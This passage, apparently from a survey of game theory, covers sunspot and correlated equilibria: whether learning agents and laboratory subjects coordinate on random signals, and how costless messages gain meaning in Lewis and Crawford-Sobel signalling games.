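The condition |β| > 1 corresponds to indeterminacy, meaning that many paths back to the steady state are consistent with rational expectations. Indeterminacy allows sunspot equilibria to exist but does not guarantee that anyone can learn them. Economists usually check whether an equilibrium can be learned with a test called expectational stability, or E-stability. They take the forecasting rule that people use, work out which rule would best fit the outcomes it produces, and move the first rule a little way towards the second. An equilibrium passes if repeating this step leads back to it after a small error.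 The test generally gives the same result as a full analysis of learning in real time.

The results of this test are mixed. In 2003, Evans and Honkapohja extended Woodford's result to a general class of models in which a single variable depends on its own expected future value, provided the sunspot has finitely many states. But in 2001 they had found that the sunspot equilibria in a well-known business-cycle model by Farmer and Guo were unstable under learning, at least with the parameter values used there, and later papers found the same in a range of related models. In linear models, a sunspot must also have exactly the right persistence. In the example above, βλ would have to equal 1, and some researchers doubt that any real signal would meet such a condition. Evans and McGough argue that this exact requirement comes from the linear approximation. They study agents who forecast with linear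 rules in a nonlinear economy, and find that a range of persistence values works. These sunspot equilibria are learnable if the linear approximation is indeterminate and learning would lead agents who ignore the sunspot to the steady state.

Even in a single economy, whether agents can learn a sunspot equilibrium may depend on their learning rule. *Adaptive Learning in Regime-Switching Models* (Branch, Davig and McGough, 2007) compares two rules in models where policy occasionally switches between regimes. Under the first, agents already know how the economy depends on its own past and estimate only averages. They can learn the sunspot equilibria if a certain condition on the model's parameters holds. Under the second, agents must also estimate how the present depends on the past, and they cannot learn these equilibria. The two rules give identical forecasts in equilibrium and differ only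 while agents are still learning, so the existence of a sunspot equilibrium is not enough to predict whether agents will reach it.

Branch, McGough and Zhu (2022), in *Statistical sunspots*, describe the older sunspot equilibria as generally unstable under reasonable learning rules. But they find another way for a sunspot to matter, even in models with only one rational equilibrium. In their model, a persistent shock that agents cannot see drives the economy. Agents can see a persistent sunspot, and they include it in their forecasting regressions. The economy's movements are persistent because the hidden shock is, but the regression attributes some of this persistence to the sunspot. Agents then act on the forecasts, so the economy begins to move with the sunspot, and this keeps the sunspot's regression coefficient away from zero.

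There are at most three such equilibria, one in which the sunspot plays no role and a symmetric pair in which it does. If expectations have only a weak effect on outcomes, only the first exists, and agents can learn it. If the effect is stronger, the pair can also exist, depending on how persistent the hidden shock and the sunspot are and how large their random movements are. The pair is then often stable under learning, while the equilibrium without the sunspot still exists but, like the even split, is unstable, so agents who start near it drift away. In the sunspot equilibria, the economy fluctuates more than it would under fully rational expectations but less than if the same agents ignored the sunspot.

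### Agents that learn whose turn it is

Cigler and Faltings (2013), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, built something close to the table with one row per value. Their agents share radio channels, and if two transmit on the same channel at once, both transmissions fail. The agents therefore have to choose differently from one another, even though they all run the same program. Before each round, they all see the same random integer between 0 and K − 1. Each agent's table lists, for every integer, either a channel to use or an instruction to stay silent.

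At the start, every agent picks a random channel for each integer. After a collision, each agent that collided gives up its claim for that integer with a fixed probability. A silent agent listens to a random channel and, if the channel is free, claims it for that integer. Once an agent is alone on a channel it stays there, and any other agent that listens to that channel finds it occupied. The process therefore ends with exactly one agent on every channel for each integer.

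With two agents and one channel, the chance that the same agent wins every integer is again 2^(1−K). For N agents and C channels, Cigler and Faltings measure fairness by the Jain index, which equals 1 when everyone gets the same share. They derive

J = CK / (CK + N − C).

With 64 agents and one channel, the fairness index is about 0.02 when the signal has one value and 0.50 when it has 64. To exceed 0.9, the signal needs more than 567 values. Adding values also lengthens learning, because the agents must settle each one separately. For K values, the proven bound on the expected number of rounds grows roughly as K log K, but in simulations with 64 agents and 32 channels, the number of rounds grew closer to linearly.

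Cigler and Faltings compared their rule with two general-purpose learning algorithms based on regret, neither of which used the signal. Both always found an allocation without collisions, but the same C agents kept the channels forever and the rest got nothing. As in the Battle of the Sexes, agents could coordinate without the signal but needed it to share. In 2011, Wang and colleagues built the rule into a real wireless network, using the transmitted data as the signal, and got two to three times the throughput of a standard random-access method.

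However, the agents in this model are designed to cooperate. If failed transmissions carried no penalty, an agent that refused to back off would win every integer, and the others could do no better than stay silent.

### Fishing by the calendar

The agents in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) had no such instructions. Up to 64 of them fished from a common stock. Each had its own small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to increase its own catch. Fish are easier to catch when the stock is high, and the stock regrows from whatever the agents leave. An agent saw only how hard it had fished in the previous step, what it had earned and the current value of an arbitrary signal, which cycled through the integers from 1 to G. It could not see the stock or the other agents. An episode lasted 500 steps unless the fish ran out first.

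Danassis and colleagues gave fishing agents either a signal with as many values as there were agents or a constant signal, which carried no information. The agents' total earnings were 258% higher on average with the varying signal, and 3,306% higher in the most extreme case. The average is hard to interpret because in some settings the agents with the constant signal destroyed the fish stock early and earned very little, so even a modest catch was a very large percentage gain. When fish were plentiful, the gain fell below 10%. The varying signal also let the agents avoid exhausting the stock across a range of scarcity that was 46% wider on average.

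In one run with four agents and four signal values, agents 1 and 3 learned to fish on the first and third values and agents 2 and 4 on the other two. In the same environment without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. In a run with two agents and three values, the agents took turns fishing on the first two values and both rested on the third, which gave the fish time to recover. The mutual information between signal and action was highest where fish were scarce but the agents still preserved them, and it fell as fish became more plentiful.

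This signal was a clock rather than a strict sunspot, because its values always came in the same order. A random signal with the same number of values could also have told the agents who should fish, but it could not have guaranteed regular rest periods. The comparison with a constant signal does not show how much of the benefit came from a common reference point and how much from regular timing. Danassis and colleagues also tried a different reinforcement learning algorithm, but could not get the agents to preserve the stock in any environment, with or without the signal.

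### Learners that can ignore the signal

The evolutionary learners that Arifovic and colleagues simulated had to learn whether a signal was worth following. Each learner stored 180 strategies, each made up of a probability of following the signal and two fallback actions, one for odd rounds and one for even. After every two rounds, the learner calculated what each strategy would have earned against its partner's actual moves. It then compared strategies in random pairs and kept the better of each pair, with occasional random changes to explore alternatives. The learner had no information about how often each signal occurred or whether its partner received one.

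In the Battle of the Sexes, one group of learners saw a recommendation to play C or D, which was the same for both partners and equally likely to be either. A second group saw @ or #, and each of their strategies also included the probability of reading @ as C and # as D rather than the reverse. A third group saw no signal. The table gives the share of rounds in which partners chose the same action, averaged over 500 runs of 60 rounds per treatment.

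| What the learners saw | Random partners, all rounds | Random partners, last ten | Fixed partners, all rounds | Fixed partners, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.6% | 98.0% | 89.9% | 98.7% |
| "C" or "D" | 87.2% | 97.6% | 86.3% | 96.3% |
| "@" or "#" | 60.8% | 73.5% | 76.1% | 93.4% |

By the last 15 rounds, the learners followed direct recommendations with an average probability of 0.97 with random partners and 0.84 with fixed ones. But they coordinated about as well without any recommendation, by settling on one action or by alternating between odd and even rounds. When the signals were the labels @ and #, the probability of following them fell to 0.30 with random partners and 0.09 with fixed ones, and these learners coordinated less often than those who saw no signal.

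This result is compatible with the argument from separate rows, in which any label will do, because the strategies work differently. A table assigns an action to each label directly, so a chance match is enough to start a convention. In these simulations, a learner had to learn both whether to follow the labels and how to interpret them, and at first both partners correctly followed a signal only about 25% of the time. The fallback actions were always available and needed no interpretation. The simulations also underpredict how often people in fixed pairs used the labels, so they probably underestimate label use by learners that can keep track of a particular partner.

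Arifovic and colleagues also tested whether learners would follow any recommendation, however poor. In Chicken, they used four sets of private recommendations over 20 rounds. Three were correlated equilibria, and the average probability of following them rose over time. The fourth recommended that both agents swerve 80% of the time, which gives an agent told to swerve a good reason to drive on. The probability of following it fell slightly, averaging 0.45 over all rounds and 0.42 in the last five. The contrast was sharper in runs of 100 rounds.

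In one of the three equilibria, a bad one, the recommendations led to a crash 20% of the time. The learners still followed them and earned 92% of the mixed equilibrium payoff, compared with 96% for learners without recommendations. Following was roughly each learner's best response to a partner who followed. Learning from payoffs can therefore teach agents to follow a signal even when both would be better off without it.

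### An algorithm built to find the best use of a signal

Ordinary learners settle on whichever convention arises by chance. *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* presents an algorithm that instead steers agents towards using a common signal in the way that maximises their total payoff. In every round, all agents see the same random number between 0 and 1. A strategy divides this interval into equal segments, up to a maximum number, and assigns an action to each segment.

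The agents act in long periods, each with three phases. In the first, each agent plays its usual strategy and records its average payoff. In the second, it may try another strategy. In the third, it keeps the new strategy only if the trial gave a noticeably higher payoff. Each agent also has a "mood". A content agent almost always sticks with its usual strategy, and becomes discontent if its payoff drops because of what others have done. A discontent agent picks strategies at random, and becomes content again with probability ε^(1−u), where ε is a small number and u is its average payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is 0.01, an agent with an average payoff of 0.5 becomes content with probability 0.10, and one with 0.9 does so with probability 0.63. Arrangements that give everyone a high payoff therefore tend to last, and with high probability the agents end up at one that maximises their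 total payoff.

This is slow because each phase must be long enough to average out the randomness in the signal, and the required length rises steeply with the number of agents. Under the paper's formula, two agents need more than 100,000 rounds per phase to detect payoff differences of 0.1.

The result is also fairly weak, because the target is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The paper's main example is a game with a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomise and earn about 1/3 each. With the signal they can earn about 1/2 each. But both players see the signal, and for each of its values, one of them could gain by changing its action for that value alone. The arrangement lasts because a content agent experiments only with playing one fixed action throughout, not with changing its response to a single segment. Agents that can learn about each segment separately, like those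 with tables, would find the better response, and the arrangement would break down.

### What breaks the mechanism

An agent that keeps a table learns about a signal value only when it occurs, so a signal with more values takes longer to learn. Seeing every value at least once takes about 8 rounds on average with four equally likely values and about 519 with a hundred. The agent cannot learn anything from a signal that never repeats, such as a precise temperature reading, unless it groups the readings. Large tables are also slow to rebuild. Cigler and Faltings simulated 32 agents with one channel and occasionally reset an agent at random, erasing everything it had learned. With 32 signal values, performance fell to the level of random access once each agent had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a reset per round. With 160 values, this happened at about 1 in 10,000. Neural networks may handle many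 values better, since they do not have to learn each one from scratch. When Danassis and colleagues gave 32 fishing agents signals of different sizes, earnings rose by 263% with 16 values and by 474% with 48.

**Different signals.** Suppose one agent conditions its actions on a coin and its partner uses a second, independent coin. Each agent's choices look random to the other, and if both vary their actions with their own coin, they match only half the time. They can solve this by conditioning on both coins, with a table row for each combination of outcomes, but ten binary signals would require 1,024 rows. Occasional misreadings of a single signal do much less damage. In simulations by Cigler and Faltings, throughput dropped only when agents saw a wrong value about 10% of the time.

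**Too little exploration.** Two Q-learners stuck on the worse action can discover the better one only if both try it in the same round. The more values a signal has, the less often this happens for each value. With ε = 0.1 and ten equally likely values, it happens after a given value once in 4,000 rounds on average. Exploration also does little to help agents use a signal that arrives late. Suppose two agents have long played C in the Battle of the Sexes when a coin is introduced, and both start any new rows with their old estimates. Agent 1 expects 9 from C and gets only 3 when both happen to try D, so it goes straight back to C. The coin would have made the split of payoffs fairer if it had been there from the start.

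**A change in the signal's distribution.** In the Battle of the Sexes, a public coin that becomes biased is still worth following, and only the division of payoffs changes. If heads comes up 90% of the time, agent 1 earns 8.4 on average and agent 2 earns 3.6. Private signals are more fragile, because an agent's best action depends on how likely its partner is to have received a different signal. In Chicken with three equally likely cards, an agent told to swerve does only slightly better by obeying. If the card that tells both to swerve comes up 80% of the time and the others 10% each, obeying earns about 6.6 on average and driving on earns 8. In the forecasting example, if a sunspot goes from switching 90% of the time to staying the same 90% of the time, βλ changes from 1.6 to −1.6 and the two averages begin to converge. Convergence is slow if people average over their whole history, because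 after 1,000 observations of a state, each new one closes only about a thousandth of the gap between the old average and what they now see.

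## What people do with meaningless signals in the laboratory

Unlike a learning agent that starts with a table of zeros, people come to a coordination problem with a shared language and hunches about how others will react to a signal. They may also wonder why an experimenter is showing it to them. Economists have run laboratory experiments to find out how much of this is needed for a random signal to change what people do.

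### Announcements in a market

An early experiment was inconclusive. In 1993, Marimon, Spear and Sunder had subjects forecast prices while a square on their screens blinked red in odd periods and yellow in even ones. For the first 16 to 20 periods, the number of traders in each generation also alternated, which was a real cause of price swings. When the experimenters then held that number fixed, subjects in four of five sessions went on forecasting alternating prices. But as Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2012) point out in an early version of *The Power of Sunspots*, the subjects may have been relying on their experience of earlier prices and ignoring the square.

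*Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) provided the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria. The experimental market had a high and a low equilibrium price, and subjects heard random announcements such as "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low". Earlier training had made subjects aware of the two prices and paired each with its announcement. In other sessions, the forecast was "sunshine" or "rain", subjects had no such training, and the announcements had no effect. Duffy and Fisher conclude that people need a common understanding of what the signal's words mean. Someone who hears "rain" has to guess whether the others take it to mean a high price or a low one. Because the wording and the training changed together, this comparison cannot separate their effects.

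The trading rules mattered too. The announcement always affected behaviour in a closed-book call market, where traders submit orders without seeing anyone else's and the trades then take place together. It did so in only four of nine cases in a double auction, where traders can watch bids and offers as they arrive. A likely reason is that the bids and offers are better evidence than the announcement of what other traders will do.

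### Labels and partners

Duffy and colleagues found something similar in the Battle of the Sexes, where a fixed partner's past moves can replace a signal. Their subjects had the same three treatments as the simulated learners of Arifovic and colleagues: no signal, a recommendation to play C or D, or the labels @ and #. The table compares how often people and learners matched.

| Partners and signal | People, all 60 rounds | People, last ten | Simulated learners, all 60 rounds |
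|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no signal | 54.8% | 59.6% | 83.6% |
| Random, "C" or "D" | 91.1% | 99.3% | 87.2% |
| Random, "@" or "#" | 58.0% | 67.4% | 60.8% |
| Fixed, no signal | 86.9% | 80.0% | 89.9% |
| Fixed, "C" or "D" | 85.7% | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Fixed, "@" or "#" | 91.5% | 100.0% | 76.1% |

With random partners, a direct recommendation almost eliminated mismatches, while the symbols @ and # helped very little. Fixed pairs had time to give the symbols a meaning, and every pair matched in all of the last ten rounds. Fixed pairs also did well without any signal, and the differences between the three fixed-partner treatments are within the margin of error.

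The simulated learners behaved much like people in most treatments, but not when random partners had no signal. In that case, several groups of people stayed close to the mixed equilibrium, while the learners nearly always found a convention. As a result, a direct recommendation raised coordination among random partners by 36 percentage points for people but by less than 4 for the learners. The simulations therefore greatly understate how much a signal helps people who play with random partners.

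Better tuning does not remove this discrepancy. Arifovic and colleagues took their main settings from earlier experiments, then searched for settings that fitted the payoffs of randomly matched subjects who received direct recommendations. For randomly matched subjects without a signal, the new settings reduced the mean squared error only from 3.87 to 3.71. They suggest that learners with a two-round memory are more likely to settle on one action, or on taking turns, than to keep mixing.

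### Signals that nobody recommends

In the later version of *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) tested whether people would follow a random signal without training or advice. In Berlin, 288 students played 80 rounds in groups of six, and were randomly paired within their group each round. Both partners chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and each earned 200 points minus one-fiftieth of the squared distance between their numbers. Partners earned the full 200 by matching on any number, but 50 was the safest choice because it earned at least 150 whatever the other partner chose. All six groups that played without a signal settled on 50, typically within three rounds.

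In another treatment, both partners saw the same random number, either 0 or 100. All six groups came to choose that number, even though they could have earned just as much by matching on 50. The signal was salient, meaning that it suggested one action so plainly that each subject could expect others to read it the same way. The equilibrium theory does not include this condition, so in theory choosing 0 whenever the screen shows 100 would work equally well, but no group did that.

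Fehr and colleagues also tested private signals. The computer drew 0 or 100, and each partner independently saw the correct number with a fixed probability. When that probability was 75%, the partners' signals matched 62.5% of the time, and all six groups learned to ignore them and choose 50. When it was 95%, the signals matched 90.5% of the time. Three groups settled on 50, but two chose about 10 after seeing 0 and about 90 after seeing 100.

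Following a private signal is not an equilibrium of this game, however accurate the signal. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two choices, so a subject's best choice is the average of what the partner might choose. If the partner follows its signal, a subject who sees 100 should choose 90.5. A partner who expects this should choose about 83 after seeing 100, and repeating the argument brings the choice down to 50. In a matching game with only two actions, following signals that agree this often could be an equilibrium, but here subjects can hedge by choosing a number in between.

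The two levels of accuracy differ in how much a subject gains by hedging. The table gives average earnings against a partner that follows its signal.

| Subject's choice | Signals agree 90.5% of the time | Signals agree 62.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 181 | 125 |
| Make the best reply | 183 | 153 |
| Always choose 50 | 150 | 150 |

With the more accurate signals, the best reply earns only about two points more than following the signal, or two euro cents in a round that counts for payment. Fehr and colleagues suggest that for some subjects this gain was not worth the effort of working out the best reply. Switching to 50 on their own would have lost them about 31 points. With the less accurate signals, even a subject who did no calculation would soon notice that 50 earns more. In the experiment, the signal's influence grew gradually as partners became more likely to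 see the same signal, whereas theory predicts a sharp break between public signals and almost public ones.

Private signals also made a public signal less useful. When subjects saw one public and one private signal, each correct 75% of the time, only five of twelve groups came to follow the public signal. Two groups settled on choosing 25 or 75 depending on the public signal, one settled on 50, and four found no common strategy. Partners chose numbers within one point of each other in 55% of pairings, compared with 83% when there was only a public signal. With two public signals, subjects tended to choose the average of the two and the rate was 89%, so the drop was not due to the number of signals.

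### Whether following has to pay

In the number game, following the public signal didn't lower players' payoffs. People are less likely to follow a signal that leads them away from an outcome that is better for everyone. Fehr and colleagues describe an experiment by Beugnot and colleagues in which three players heard a random announcement of "work" or "strike". Players earned more if they all worked than if they all went on strike, and working was no riskier. Subjects drifted towards working whichever announcement they heard.

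However, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2019), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, observed coordination on random announcements in an economy where high employment was more profitable than low employment. Some groups appeared to settle at the high or the low level instead. A meaningless signal can therefore draw people away from the best available outcome, but it does not do so reliably.

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested private recommendations that would raise or lower payoffs. At the University of Pittsburgh, 192 subjects played Chicken, with the 7, 3, 9 and 0 payoffs used earlier, against changing opponents. They played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, and knew how likely each pair of recommendations was. There were four sets, which the simulated learners later faced too:

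- The "good" set was equivalent to the earlier draw of three equally likely cards.
- The "Nash" set worked like a coin flip that decides which driver swerves.
- The "bad" set told both to drive on 20% of the time and otherwise told one to swerve.
- The "very good" set told both to swerve 80% of the time, and was the only one that was not a correlated equilibrium.

| Recommendations | Average payoff if all follow | Actual average payoff | Followed "drive on" | Followed "swerve" |
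|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 5.44 | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| Nash | 6.00 | 5.65 | 56.7% | 77.7% |
| Bad | 4.80 | 5.18 | 47.7% | 63.1% |
| Very good | 6.80 | 5.35 | 51.1% | 60.8% |

Subjects who ignored the recommendations and played the mixed equilibrium would appear to follow "drive on" 40% of the time and "swerve" 60% of the time. Subjects followed the good and Nash recommendations clearly more often than this, while the other two sets had little effect. Even where subjects did respond, their average payoffs did not differ significantly from those in the other sets.

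Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations only if these form a correlated equilibrium and pay more than the available Nash equilibria. The evidence for the second condition is fairly weak. It comes from one set of recommendations that doesn't meet it, tested in four sessions. Even then, in the last five of the 20 rounds, subjects followed the instruction to drive on significantly more often than the mixed equilibrium predicts.

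The bad recommendations may also have failed because too few people followed them. Following was the best reply to an opponent who followed, but many opponents did not, so subjects who followed more often did not make more profitable choices. The simulated learners followed the bad recommendations 78.5% of the time, compared with 54.1% for people. Unlike the learners, people knew the probabilities and could see from the start that following the recommendations would sometimes make both drivers crash.

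### Trust that the other person will follow

Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, directly tested the role of trust. They also used a version of Chicken with private recommendations. If both players followed the recommendations, each would earn 31.125 on average, compared with 20.4 in the mixed equilibrium. Subjects followed them about 80% of the time. Cason and Sharma see this as reluctance, but Duffy and Feltovich find that reading somewhat pessimistic.

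The payoffs may explain why some subjects hesitated. If the partner was sure to obey, a subject told to swerve would earn 21 on average whether they swerved or drove on. Swerving was less risky, since it earned 9 or 39 instead of 3 or 48. But if the subject suspected that the partner would swerve more often than instructed, driving on had the higher expected payoff.

To remove that suspicion, Cason and Sharma had people play against robots that always followed recommendations, and people then followed their own recommendations more often. They may have done so because they did not mind treating a robot unfairly or did not resent its earnings, so in a control treatment the robots' earnings went to other human subjects. The recommendations still worked, which suggests that people had failed to follow them because they did not trust the other player to do so, rather than because they cared how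 much the other player earned.

A more recent experiment suggests that most people understand how a shared random signal can help. Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, asked subjects to design recommendations for robots that would follow them only if doing so was in the robots' interest. Within five attempts, 79% found the fair and efficient solution for the Battle of the Sexes, a coin flip between the two equilibria. In two versions of Chicken, only 18% and 30% found the best design, but more than 90% found one that the robots would follow. Subjects had more trouble with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where 37% found the solution and many kept recommending cooperation that no robot would accept.

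### Obeying the signal or the experimenter

Subjects may follow a signal because they think the experimenter wants them to. Duffy and Feltovich tried to reduce this pressure by telling subjects that the recommendations were optional and using a quiz to check that they understood. The "very good" recommendations provided a further test, because they would have given the highest payoffs if everyone had followed them, so subjects who wanted to please the experimenter had a strong reason to comply. Yet the outcomes were not significantly different from those without recommendations, and in the last five rounds subjects followed only 22.7% of the recommendations to drive on. Duffy and Feltovich still acknowledge that the word "recommendation" may have had some influence.

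Fehr and colleagues avoided that word and presented the signals as random numbers. Subjects answered questions beforehand to confirm they understood that the signals did not affect their pay. They learned to ignore weakly correlated private signals, which they should have followed as well as the public ones if they had simply been doing whatever the screen showed.

These comparisons make simple obedience an unlikely explanation for the main results, but the experimenter may still affect what subjects expect of each other. If I think my partner will follow the recommendation on the screen, I should follow it too, even if I have no wish to please anyone. Reading a recommendation aloud to the whole room gives everyone a reason to expect that others will follow it. Outside the laboratory, people often have to work out which of many random events others are watching, so experiments probably overstate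 how easily people come to coordinate on a sunspot.

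## How costless messages acquire meaning

Unlike a sunspot, a message is chosen by a sender, who can base it on something the listener does not know. If the sender does this consistently, the listener can gain by acting on the message, even though the message changes no payoff. This kind of communication is hard to start because neither agent gains by being the only one to abandon the babbling equilibrium. Learning agents can start it by accident, without any prior idea of what the messages mean.

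### The signalling game

Lewis described the basic situation in *Convention*. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends one of several messages. A receiver sees the message but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has one act that fits it, and both agents earn 1 if the receiver chooses that act and nothing otherwise.

In the smallest version, states 1 and 2 are equally likely, the messages are A and B, and the acts are 1 and 2. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that this game has two signalling systems, which are codes that let the agents succeed every time. In one, A stands for state 1 and B for state 2, and in the other the meanings are swapped. The agents don't care which code they use as long as they use the same one. If they babble instead, they succeed half the time.

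### From an accident to a code

Suppose both agents learn by Roth-Erev reinforcement, with totals that start at 1. It is easiest to picture the totals as balls in urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and each holds one A ball and one B ball. The receiver has one urn for each message, and each holds one ball for act 1 and one for act 2. In every round, each agent draws a ball from the urn that applies, does what it indicates and puts it back. If the act fits the state, each adds another ball of the kind it drew. After a failure, nothing changes. The first four rounds might go like this:

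| Round | State | Message | Act | Payoff | Balls added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A | 2 | 1 | An A to the sender's urn for state 2; a 2 to the receiver's urn for A |
| 2 | 1 | A | 2 | 0 | None |
| 3 | 1 | B | 1 | 1 | A B to the sender's urn for state 1; a 1 to the receiver's urn for B |
| 4 | 2 | A | 2 | 1 | An A to the sender's urn for state 2; a 2 to the receiver's urn for A |

The success in round 1 is luck, but it makes the receiver respond to A with act 2 two-thirds of the time. In state 1, which the agents have not yet met, the receiver will now choose the right act only a third of the time after A, but still half the time after B. The first success in state 1 is therefore one and a half times as likely to come from B as from A.

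In round 3 it does come from B, and all four urns now hold more balls for the code in which A stands for 2 and B for 1. The agents' chance of success has risen from 50% to about 56%, and after round 4 it is about 59%. Once every urn holds ten balls for this code and one for the other, they succeed 83% of the time, and at a hundred to one, 98%. If the sender had happened to send B in round 1, the opposite code would have had the head start.

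### Why babbling does not last

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, proved that these agents always find a code. Their argument turns on how far the sender's use of the messages differs between the states. Let x₁A be the share of all the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1, define the other three shares in the same way, and let

Q = x₁A x₂B − x₁B x₂A.

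When the sender uses A and B in the same proportions in both states, Q is zero and the messages carry no information. The chance of success is 1/2 + Q²/(2D), where D is the product of the shares of balls belonging to state 1, state 2, message A and message B. After round 1 above, Q is −0.04 and the chance of success is 51.4%. The agents never do worse than guessing, and they do better whenever Q is positive or negative. Successes then reinforce the difference in message use between the states, so Q moves further from zero on average. Babbling is therefore unstable, like the even split between two actions in the matching game.

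Argiento and colleagues show that the randomness of the draws always pushes the agents far enough from babbling that they do not stall near it. This needed proof even though babbling is unstable, because each new ball changes the proportions less as the urns fill. With probability 1, the proportion of successful rounds approaches 100%, and the two codes are equally likely to form. If the urns start with different numbers of balls, a code still forms, but one may be more likely than the other.

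The proof requires the two states to be equally likely. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, a receiver that always chooses act 1 succeeds in 90% of rounds, so using the messages can raise its success rate by at most 10 percentage points. In simulations where one state was more likely, Argiento and colleagues found that the receiver could learn to ignore the messages and always choose the act that suits that state.

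### Codes that stay ambiguous

With three states, three messages and three acts, a perfect code is not guaranteed even when the states are equally likely. Suppose the sender uses A in states 1 and 2, and either B or C in state 3. The receiver chooses act 3 after B or C and guesses between acts 1 and 2 after A. They always succeed in state 3 and succeed half the time in the other two, so they succeed in two-thirds of rounds. B and C are synonyms, while A is a bottleneck, a message that stands for more than one state. The sender alone cannot do better by using B for state 1, because the receiver would still respond with act 3.

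Argiento and colleagues saw simulations end in such codes, but learning was so slow that they could not tell whether the agents would stay there. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that, for any number of states and messages, the agents have a positive probability of ending up with an imperfect code, even though their expected payoff rises on average as they learn.

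In the codes where this can happen, the states and messages fall into separate groups. Each group contains either one state and all the messages that stand for it, or one message and all the states it stands for. Hu and colleagues' formula for expected payoffs implies that the long-run success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. For example, five states and five messages in four groups give a success rate of 80%. The theorem establishes that some agents will get stuck in this way, but not how often.

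### When the sender wants a different action

So far, both agents have wanted the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much a sender can convey when it wants the receiver to do something slightly different from what is best for the receiver. For example, an adviser may gain when clients invest more than they should.

In the standard example, the state θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The sender sees θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a. The payoffs are

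- receiver: −(a − θ)²
- sender: −(a − θ − b)²

The receiver wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to exceed the state by b, called the bias. If b is 0.1 and the receiver takes every report literally, a sender that sees a state of 0.3 will report 0.4. A receiver that understands this will subtract 0.1, which gives the sender a reason to add more, so exact reports cannot be trusted.

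Babbling is still an equilibrium, whatever the bias, with the receiver choosing 0.5 after every message.

Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval the state is in. With two intervals that meet at t, the receiver's best actions are the midpoints, t/2 and (1 + t)/2. A sender at exactly t must be indifferent between them, which means that its preferred action, t + b, lies halfway between the two. This gives

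t = 1/2 − 2b.

A vague message can be credible even when a precise one would not be. For b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that sees 0.2 wants the action to be 0.3, so it would gain from a small exaggeration. But the only higher action is 0.65, which is much too high, so it sends the low message.

The receiver's average loss falls from 0.083 under babbling to 0.031 with the two intervals, and the sender's falls from 0.093 to 0.041. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, points out that the two agents rank the equilibria in the same order in this example, because the bias adds b² to the sender's loss in every equilibrium.

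With more than two intervals, the same condition makes each one 4b longer than the one below it. N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. This allows at most seven intervals when b is 0.01, three when it is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25, babbling is the only equilibrium.

### Two learners with different interests

This analysis shows which codes would be stable among agents who understand each other's strategies, but not whether learners would find them. Condorelli and Furlan (2023) tested this by simulation in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*. They used six equally likely states (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), six messages and eleven actions spaced 0.1 apart, and ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

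The sender kept a table of estimates with one row per state, and the receiver kept one with a row per message. Both updated their estimates like the Q-learners described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1. They learned independently and remembered past rounds only through their estimates. Each agent explored using softmax, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(estimate/τ). The "temperature" τ started at 0.1 and gradually fell towards zero. At the starting temperature, an action whose estimate is 0.1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. When τ has fallen to 0.01, after about 460,000 rounds, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

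With only six states, full revelation is possible if the bias is small. A sender with a bias below 0.1 would rather tell the truth than exaggerate by one step of 0.2. If the bias is larger, the groups of states must grow from bottom to top, as the intervals do in the continuous version. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for each bias, calculated from these conditions. The last column shows the mutual information between state and message as a share of its value under full revelation.

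| Bias | States that share a message | Receiver's average loss | Information sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | None | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 0.017 | 56% |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.037 | 36% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.067 | 25% |
| Above 0.3 | All | 0.117 | 0% |

All the simulations converged, and most reached a Nash equilibrium almost exactly. The exceptions were at a few levels of bias near 0.1, where full revelation stops being an equilibrium, and near 0.3, where babbling becomes the only equilibrium. Even there, an agent could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best response.

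The agents sent less information as the bias grew. When the bias was between 0.1 and 0.3, they ended up at either the most or the second most informative equilibrium. Below 0.1, they often sent less information than was possible. They revealed everything only when the bias was close to zero, and at about 0.05 they were already using the three-group code that is the best available just above 0.1.

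This result is less optimistic than some of the theory. For example, *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011) studies agents who repeatedly choose their best responses to one another, and gives conditions under which the only stable equilibrium is one with the largest possible number of actions.

Condorelli and Furlan suggest that learners drop to the second-best equilibrium when the sender becomes nearly indifferent between it and the best one. This fits a sender whose state is at the edge of a group. It cannot describe the sender's average payoff, because the bias lowers that payoff by the same b² in either equilibrium. For example, in the code where 0 and 0.2 share a message, a sender with a bias of 0.19 wants an action of 0.39 in state 0.2. The low message leads to 0.1 and the high one to 0.7, which are 0.29 and 0.31 away, so a small error in the sender's estimates is enough to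 make it send the wrong message.

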